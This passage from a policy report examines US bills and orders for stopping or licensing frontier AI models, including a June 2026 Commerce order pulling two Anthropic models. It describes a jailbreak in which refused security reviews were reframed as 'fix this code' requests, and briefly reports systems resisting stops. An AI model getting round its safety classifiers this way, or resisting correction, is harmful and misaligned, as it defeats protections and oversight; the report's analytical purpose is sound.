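The FRONTIER Act has no exclusion for testing and expressly covers development and internal use, so it fits the July incident better. It would still be hard to apply, because the break-in caused far less than $1 billion of damage and the Secretary would have had to find a material risk that the same model would do far worse. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to strengthen the bill with rules on containing models because of the incident.

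The AI Kill Switch Act also has a loophole for companies whose shutdown mechanism fails. If a "technical defect" leads to a violation, it does not count as a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A developer that receives an order could report that its shutdown mechanism did not work and have 30 days to repair it without a penalty.

The two bills would also conflict if Congress passed both unchanged. The FRONTIER Act would bar all federal officials, including the President, from using any other law to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, unless that law expressly mentioned section 8. The AI Kill Switch Act does not mention it, so a developer that received an order from Homeland Security could argue that the order was really about catastrophic risk and was unenforceable.

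### How often anyone stopped a harmful AI system

Perez's study of past incidents gives some evidence about which part of these bills matters more, the legal authority to stop a system or the duty to make stopping possible. He took 1,480 reports, covering 2003 to 2026, from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm and near-harm involving AI. He used 80 to develop his categories, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classify the other 1,400. He removed 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

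In 972 of these, or 80 percent, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. Of the 241 stops, companies made 76 by their own decision, governments or agencies ordered 58, and courts ordered 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in 34 cases, and an automatic technical cutoff worked in 32.

Perez also recorded whether anyone could have intervened in each of the 972 incidents without a stop. In 340, a means of stopping the system was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, no such means was available. He classified the gap as legal if the technology to stop the system existed but nobody had the authority to require its use, and as technical if the technology did not exist yet.

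| Incidents in which a stop was possible but something was missing | Legal gap | Technical gap |
|---|---|---|
| All | 506 | 126 |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Agents acting with little supervision (any harm) | 5 | 30 |

The total supports giving officials new powers to order a stop less than it first appears to, because most of the legal gaps concern harms such as deepfakes, false information and biased decisions, which neither House bill is designed to address. For agents and physical harm, companies usually lacked the technical means to carry out a stop order, so a new power to issue one would not have helped in those cases. This supports the AI Kill Switch Act's duty to maintain a shutdown capability. The FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders contains no such duty.

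But the evidence for that conclusion is thin. Of the 30 technical gaps involving agents, 15 concerned vehicles, eight concerned robots, and only six concerned software agents, the kind that attacked Hugging Face. Perez used a copy of the database from May 2026, so it excludes that summer's incidents. He found only two cases of a system resisting an attempt to stop it. In one, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it.

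The total of 506 legal gaps also depends heavily on Perez's decision to treat the spread of AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, as a legal problem, although he accepts that nobody can reliably screen it in advance. Someone who gave more weight to that difficulty would classify many of these cases as technical. In about 80 percent of cases, the two language models agreed on what had stopped a system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 percent. Perez settled their disagreements using rules he had set beforehand. He also rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or important, and changed five. The database relies on public reports, so it is more likely to miss incidents that somebody stopped before they did harm.

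His survey of laws shows that some countries already allow officials to act against a running system. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require a developer, service provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or health. The recipient must comply unless it has "good cause" not to, and a resisting firm would probably claim that it does. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, lets the authorities suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. In China, regulators can suspend a generative AI service if its provider refuses to correct a violation. None of these laws specifies how to coordinate a stop when one company runs the model and others run the tools, servers and programs an agent is using.

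### Prospects in the new Congress

Congress had not enacted any power to stop AI systems by October 2026 (Perez). House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau et al.).

Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), and their sponsors would have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). John Thune and Ted Cruz, Republicans who were among the senators negotiating the duty-of-care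 bill, will lose their posts, Thune as majority leader and Cruz as a committee chairman.

A larger majority does not guarantee a law. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that AI legislation would have to survive a veto by a president who favours light regulation. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them. Even ending a filibuster, the Senate's usual means of blocking a bill, takes 60 votes. The FRONTIER Act may have a better chance than the AI Kill Switch Act because its sponsor is a Republican and it would replace state safety rules with a single national standard, which many developers want. Until a bill passes, federal officials who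 want to stop a model have to rely on laws written for other purposes, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026.

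## The June 2026 US order that took two Anthropic models offline

The Commerce Department based its June 2026 order on an export control law. Anthropic disagreed with the order but withdrew both models from every customer the same evening.

### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both ran on the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was for the public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers checked each of its conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a trick that got slightly past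 them would probably still not reach anything dangerous.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, found a jailbreak, or a way round these safeguards. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a description by Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read the researchers' report after Anthropic shared it with her. The researchers took open-source code with known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked Fable 5 to review it for security problems. When the model refused, they asked it to "fix this code", and in several manual steps turned its corrections into scripts that tested the repairs. A correction reveals where the flaw was, so an attacker could in principle use the same method on somebody else's software. Anthropic confirmed that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit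 a flaw.

According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon contacted administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. An official told Axios that the government then spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that the company refused. The accounts agree that Anthropic kept the models available after officials had asked it to stop.

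The government and Anthropic disagree about whether the request was reasonable. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Anthropic's side replied that the jailbreak was simple and worked on other companies' models. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the release date several times without hearing an objection.

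Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred Anthropic from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere, including those it employed, without a licence. According to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that evening that the company could not keep the model available on those terms. Lutnick answered, "That's the point." Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

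### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on 15 June, and talks continued almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to the law firm Spencer Fane (2026). Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

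The government had not published any conditions for lifting the order. Anthropic says that in the meantime it trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but interrupts more ordinary programming work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing for joint research. No statute penalises Anthropic for breaking these promises, although Commerce could respond with another letter.

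### What an "is informed" letter does

American export controls mostly work through published rules about which goods and technologies need a licence for which destinations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, privately notifying it that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without the public notice and comments that normally precede a new federal rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China.

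The letter to Anthropic made it unlawful to provide the models to foreigners "until further notice" and explained how to apply for a licence, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It did not formally order Anthropic to shut anything down. Delay then hurt Anthropic, as it hurts any firm waiting for a licence.

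Early commentators had to guess which legal power Commerce was using. Just Security thought it was probably one that concerns weapons of mass destruction. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions that it actually cites:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
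- Section 744.22 of the export regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Lutnick said in the letter that there was a risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, but he did not give the facts behind this claim or explain which military-intelligence uses he had in mind.

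Neither provision fits the order well. The second concerns a short list of countries, but the letter also covered Canadians, Britons and Anthropic's foreign engineers in California. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the claimed risk some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using it to justify a worldwide requirement. On the first provision, four members of the House of Representatives read the statute as requiring consultation between agencies and public notice before Commerce can control an emerging technology. In their letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked Lutnick whether he had followed those steps and on what basis he could skip them.

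### Whether using a model remotely is an export

When a customer in Toronto sends a question to a model running in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia and only text crosses the border. Commerce treated this exchange as an export. It also relied on the "deemed exports" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country.

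The argument is strongest for the weights. They are the technology itself, as Rozenshtein points out, so letting a foreign employee work with them probably counts as a release. But a control on the weights alone would not have taken Fable 5 off the market, because ordinary users never receive them. It would mainly have kept some of Anthropic's researchers away from the model, perhaps including some needed to repair the safeguards.

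The government's own past positions weaken its case where ordinary users are concerned. BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release. Its advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on its website, treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls unless the provider also transfers technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. That suggests many members thought BIS lacked this power, though legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

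Commerce could defend the order in two ways. First, it could point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a copy of its abilities. Anthropic has itself accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay counters by comparing a chatbot's answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Under the same regulations, giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can, with much effort, reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably does not make a chatbot's answers a controlled release.

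Second, Commerce could argue that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers some of what a model writes. It would not cover most of what Fable's users asked for. To justify cutting off all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, so the argument depends on the disputed Amazon report. The letter also named the models as the controlled items and did not mention particular outputs.

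Commerce's claim to authority over ordinary use looks weak but not hopeless, and Rozenshtein considered the legal framework at least plausible. A customer, Legion LegalTech, brought the first legal challenge, suing in Washington on 23 June to have the order cancelled (The Next Web, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the judge little to decide.

### Why Anthropic complied within hours

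The penalties made it dangerous for a company, even one with a decent legal argument, to keep the models running and wait for the government to prove its case. Under the export statute in the U.S. Code, a person who wilfully breaks an order faces a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic could afford a large fine, but paying it would not have kept its managers out of prison. Executives who had received a signed letter from the Commerce Secretary would have struggled to claim that they did not know about the order.

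The civil penalties also grow with the scale of the breach, because Commerce can fine each violation up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. By Anthropic's count, Fable 5 had been available to hundreds of millions of people. If Commerce treated each foreign customer as a separate violation, the maximum fine for 10,000 customers would be at least $3 billion. The department must give notice and hold a formal hearing before any fine is due, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute.

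As well as fining a company, Commerce can bar it from exporting any controlled item, according to the text on Counsel Stack. After a criminal conviction, Commerce can deny export privileges for up to ten years, and the company must forfeit property it used in the offence or gained from it. If remote use is an export and Commerce had extended its controls to Anthropic's other models, such a ban could have ended most of the company's foreign business. It would be the kind of incapacitating sanction that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended for firms that fines do not deter.

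Anthropic could instead have complied and sued, but a court was unlikely to grant quick relief. Congress largely exempted Commerce's export decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. In 2021 a federal appeals court held, in a dispute over files for 3D-printed guns, that this exemption made the decisions "in effect, judicially unreviewable", according to the summary in Hall Approved's *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*. A company can still argue, for example, that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the department's authority. FedEx made both arguments against the export regulations, but a federal court dismissed its case in 2020, in a ruling available on Justia. Under BIS's *Judicial review of agency action*, Commerce can show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the company.

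thezvi guessed that Anthropic would probably win if a judge considered the merits, but thought that suing would mostly end the chance of a negotiated settlement. Anthropic had other reasons to avoid a second fight with the administration. It was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public only weeks earlier. Even an urgent request for an injunction might have taken as long as the talks did.

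Anthropic's remaining options for avoiding the order were no better. It could hardly have hidden a model that it was selling to the public, and moving the models to a data centre abroad would itself have been an export that needed a licence.

The order left a large gap because it restricted only foreigners. It did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using the models internally or American customers from buying access. Fable 5 disappeared from the US market because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. As the R Street Institute notes, customers register for a cloud model with little more than an email address, and the company can see their internet address. A developer that had checked its customers' passports in advance could have obeyed the order and kept selling to Americans, who might include the amateur attacker in the power-grid dispute.

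### Speed and evidence

Anthropic withdrew the models about a day after Amazon contacted officials. The FAA, which had far more experience with such decisions, took three days to ground the 737 MAX after the second crash. The June order is good evidence that a government can get a frontier model off the market quickly if the developer fears the penalties. It is weaker evidence that a government could do the same when the developer doesn't fear them, because Anthropic switched the models off itself.

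Whether the government was right to act depends partly on what officials should have to prove before restricting a model. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two approaches. Under the first, a government restricts a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary can already do. Anthropic's defence relies on this test. The company repeated the exploit demonstration from the Amazon report with eight other models, and all of them succeeded, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Under the second approach, a dangerous capability is enough, even if adversaries can get it elsewhere. This is easier for an agency to apply, and it recognises that nobody can recall a capability once it has spread. But nearly every frontier model has some capability that officials could call dangerous, so they could restrict almost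 any of them.

A stronger argument for the order than the Amazon demonstration itself is that the same technique might have unlocked much more serious hacking, even if what it unlocked in the demonstration was minor. thezvi, who rejects this argument, proposes a way to test it. The test would use a real program with an unpatched flaw that Mythos 5 can find and exploit but weaker models cannot. People who do not know where the flaw is would attack the program using Fable 5 and the Amazon technique, and testers would compare their results with those of people using the weaker models. Officials would have learned much more from such a test than from arguing over whether "fix this code" counts as a jailbreak.

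The government has not shown that it had evidence of this kind. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the order followed from "our evaluation of the risks" and not from a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). He pointed to CAISI as the part of Commerce that assesses models. He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the letter, and said that no such review was needed. Yet according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is correct, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified an emergency, though strong safeguards can still have one serious flaw.

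The order may have weakened American security in other ways. It took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders, many of whom were using it to find and repair flaws. Mythos 5 was available only to those defenders and already had fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable's safeguards was little reason to withdraw Mythos 5 too. Britain asked for an exemption for its nationals and companies, and the administration refused. More than 80 security executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

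Without a published standard, outsiders also could not tell whether Commerce was responding to a danger or punishing a company the administration disliked. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach the level Mythos had set. That would explain why only Anthropic received a letter, but the government published no measurements to support the claim. The four House members asked for the criteria, the technical evaluations and the conditions for restoring access. Two of them, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced their bills for statutory stop orders five weeks later.

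### OpenAI's delayed release and the licensing argument

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reported that some officials accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" this order, but the framework did not yet exist when Fable 5 came out.

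OpenAI was about to release a new model, GPT-5.6. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to restrict it to partners the government approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to limit a model before its release. OpenAI agreed, and the next day it opened a preview to about 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, about two weeks later than planned.

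The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events together amount to licensing without a statute. The think tank, which is critical of Trump, says the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Officials could therefore favour one company over another, or give one political party's organisations early access to a model, without anyone outside knowing. The think tank accepts that a president may need power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but it wants Congress to grant that power openly, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

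The White House rejects this description. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received a "green light", an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and cited the June executive order as barring mandatory licensing. But the order provides only that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a licensing or preclearance requirement, and it separately preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The export letter, which imposed a licence requirement on a released model ten days later, was therefore legally compatible with the order.

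OpenAI did not strictly need a licence, because it could lawfully have released GPT-5.6 without approval. But it had just seen what happened to a rival that turned down a request. Kessler made the connection fairly explicit when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate. He said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that wants to avoid such a letter has to treat a request much like a licence condition, even though requests come without published criteria, a deadline for a decision or a right of appeal.

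OpenAI's case does not prove that fear of a letter caused the delay. The company began cooperating before the action against Anthropic, having shown GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month. It had also expected that it might have to stagger the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It had not expected officials to approve each customer, and the threat of a letter more plausibly explains why it accepted that condition. A developer willing to go to court could still refuse, and the government would then have to defend its reading of export law before a judge.

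### Anthropic's conditions for lawful blocking

Anthropic objected to this order but not to the government having the power to stop models. Days before the letter, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found that it posed unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and argued that this order was none of these. It added that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything, because every safeguard in use has some weakness.

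After the controls ended, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two. A regulator could apply a published scale like this equally to every company. But developers would be writing the test for restricting their own products, so the regulator itself would have to set the threshold for action.

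Anthropic's principles also leave open how much of the process a government may postpone in an emergency. A full outside assessment of Fable 5 might have taken weeks, while the model stayed on sale. A statute could let officials halt a model before such an assessment but require them to show their evidence to an independent body within days. Under that rule, Commerce would have had to defend its reading of the Amazon report before the end of June.

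## Licences and approvals that a regulator can withhold or revoke

A company that needs a licence may not sell its product until an official grants one, so the product stays off the market if officials are slow, short of staff or unsure of their evidence. If the company is subject only to stop orders, the same delay leaves the product on sale. Commerce's export letter imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic overnight, but most licensing laws impose theirs openly and in advance.

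Under a 1938 American statute, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety data inadequate and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. If she had done nothing, Merrell could have started selling the drug. By late 1961 doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. Congress reversed the default that October, and companies have since needed FDA approval before selling a new drug.

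The old law also let companies supply unapproved drugs to doctors for research. Merrell gave about 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors, and some of their patients had babies with birth defects. A licence to release an AI model would have a similar gap if it did not cover internal use or previews for selected customers.

### Proof, delay and lawsuits

In the power-grid dispute, a regulator that wanted to stop the model would have to show that it was dangerous, whereas under a licence requirement the developer would have to show that it was safe enough. The burden of proof matters most when test results are ambiguous, because the side that bears it then loses.

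Delay in getting a licence can ruin an applicant. The Long Island Lighting Company spent more than $5 billion on the Shoreham nuclear plant in New York, which was essentially complete by the mid-1980s. Local governments refused to take part in evacuation planning, and the company did not get a full-power licence until April 1989. By then it had agreed to close the plant, which never sold any power commercially.

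A lawsuit helps a company that has been refused a licence less than it helps one fighting a stop order. A company can go back to selling if a judge pauses the stop order, but pausing a refusal still leaves the applicant without a licence. Even a judge who finds the refusal unlawful will usually send the application back to the agency for a new decision.

A regulator loses much of its advantage once it grants a licence. A US federal agency must normally give the holder written notice and a chance to correct the breach before it starts to revoke a licence, unless the breach was wilful or public safety requires faster action. The agency then usually has to prove its case. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on limited evidence. A larger trial found in 2019 that it did not work. FDA staff proposed withdrawing it in October 2020, but the manufacturer kept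 selling it until the agency's final decision in April 2023.

A licence may also outlast its expiry date, because under general federal law it does not lapse while the agency considers a renewal application filed on time. The original licence for a reactor at Indian Point, north of New York City, ran out in September 2013, but the reactor operated lawfully for almost five more years before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) renewed it. If Congress wanted a model to come off the market when its licence expired, an AI statute would have to exclude this rule.

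### Nuclear plants, airlines, medicines and banks

The table sets out how four American licensing regimes work.

| Permission | What the applicant must show | How the regulator takes it away | If the firm carries on without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operating licence | Reasonable assurance that the plant will not endanger the public; technical and financial competence | NRC order, effective at once if safety requires it | Up to ten years in prison for wilful operation |
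| Air-carrier certificate | That it has the equipment and ability to fly safely under the rules | An appeal suspends the order unless the FAA declares an emergency; a separate safety board then has 60 days to decide | Fine for each flight; court injunction |
| Medicine approval | Safety, and substantial evidence from well-controlled trials that the drug works | Hearing first, unless the health secretary finds an imminent hazard | Seizure of stock; injunction; up to three years in prison for fraud or a repeat offence |
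| Bank charter and deposit insurance | Enough capital, competent managers, and a plan likely to succeed without undue risk to the insurance fund | To end insurance: notice, time to correct the problem, then a hearing | Up to five years in prison for taking deposits without authority |

Deposit insurance works differently from the other permissions because customers do much of the enforcing. Few people would leave their savings in a bank that had lost its insurance, even though existing deposits stay covered for at least six months. Losing an AI licence could have a similar effect if large customers, such as banks and hospitals, were allowed to buy only from licensed developers.

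### The suspension of Cruise

In 2023 Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. It needed permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles to operate the cars without a driver, and from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers.

On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then began to pull the car over, and the car dragged her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

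Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that the company showed officials video only up to the car's first stop and did not mention that the car had moved again. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to play the full video but had internet connection problems, and that nobody pointed out the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency, asked for the complete footage and received it on 13 October.

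On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect and no end date. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Because misrepresentation was itself a ground for suspension, the DMV did not have to wait for engineers to agree on what was wrong with the software.

Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars in other states too, where the DMV had no authority. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off about a quarter of its staff. Over the next year it paid $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator and $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report. Cruise never regained its California driverless permits, and General Motors, which had spent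 more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, too little to explain its collapse. The suspension probably doesn't explain all of it either, since General Motors also blamed the cost of the business and growing competition. But during the suspension, Cruise had hundreds of cars and no driverless service in its main market, which gave it a strong reason to do what regulators asked.

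California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could enforce its permit rule for self-driving cars even against a company that refused to apply, but only within the state. In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit, arguing that it did not need one because an employee sat behind the wheel. A week later the DMV revoked the registrations of all 16 cars, which made it illegal to drive them on public roads. Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, where one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018.

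### Proposals to license AI

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues proposed licensing the deployment, and perhaps the development, of frontier models. The idea had unusual support at the time. That May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that he would create an agency to license the most capable AI systems and revoke the licences of developers that broke safety rules. But Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition of a frontier model was not precise enough for a regulation. They wanted to cover models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, because a regulator has to decide which models to cover before anybody knows which ones have them.

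Later bills adopted parts of the idea. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have created a federal office to review models for national-security risks and banned the deployment of risky ones. It lapsed when that Congress ended. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would require developers to put advanced systems through a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, according to *S. 2938*, Legisletter's page tracking the bill.

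ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has published a fuller scheme. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licences:

- a training licence for models that use more than 10^25 computing operations, for which the developer must submit plans to reduce risks and to shut the system down;
- a compute licence for data centres and cloud providers that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second, which must track their hardware and check who their customers are;
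- an application licence for companies building on a licensed model, with automatic approval if they do not significantly increase its capabilities.

The regulator could also revoke licences, delete AI systems and prosecute developers that built prohibited capabilities, even in models below the threshold for a training licence. The threshold for licensing data centres, 10^17 operations a second, is very low. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach it, but they would need more than three years at full speed to train a model that required a training licence. The regulator would therefore have to license many small data centres that could not realistically build a frontier model on their own.

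*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, goes furthest. It would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". It would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

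This bill is an extreme form of the reversed default, because the pause would continue even if Congress never gave the department enough money to hire its staff. Developers would then have a strong reason to lobby for a well-funded regulator. The sanctions are severe enough to make a company take the charter seriously. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which the sponsors' summary does not explain but which normally means dissolving the company.

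Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Casar has since suggested a narrower bill for the new Congress, aimed only at AI that builds better AI.

### A permission that costs $10,000 a day to ignore

The FRONTIER Act contains a rule that looks like a licence. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file at the Commerce Department. The rule covers developers that, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They would have to renew the statement every year and pay a fee.

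The penalty for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. At its October revenue rate, Anthropic took in $10,000 about every four seconds, enough to cover a year of penalties in about 24 minutes. Defying an emergency order under the same bill would cost up to a thousand times as much per day. If the $10,000 were the only consequence, a developer could operate without a statement and treat the penalty as a small fee.

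The $10,000 penalty may not be the only consequence of breaking the registration rule. The section that contains the rule also sets a general penalty of up to $1 million a day for violating "this section", and lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction. A developer would argue that the specific penalty replaces the general one, and courts often read statutes that way. That argument is weaker against an injunction, because the registration rule provides no alternative to it. A court could order the developer to file the statement or stop operating, and could punish disobedience as contempt. The rule's strength would then depend mostly on whether the Attorney General chose to sue.

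Even a much larger penalty would not make this rule a licence that could keep a dangerous model off the market. The statement, like New York's, mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, which would at least tell officials where to send an order. The bill does not let officials refuse a complete statement or cancel one because a model is unsafe. In the power-grid dispute, the developer could file its form, pay the fee and carry on selling.

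The bill's only real licences are for the largest developers' outside reviewers. The Commerce Department would have to revoke a reviewer's licence if models it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless the reviewer had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. That gives reviewers a good reason to report faults, but an unfavourable review would not automatically stop a model. The bill would also probably prevent states from requiring their own approval for AI models on catastrophic-risk grounds, so a developer could avoid both federal and state licensing.

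### Objections to licensing

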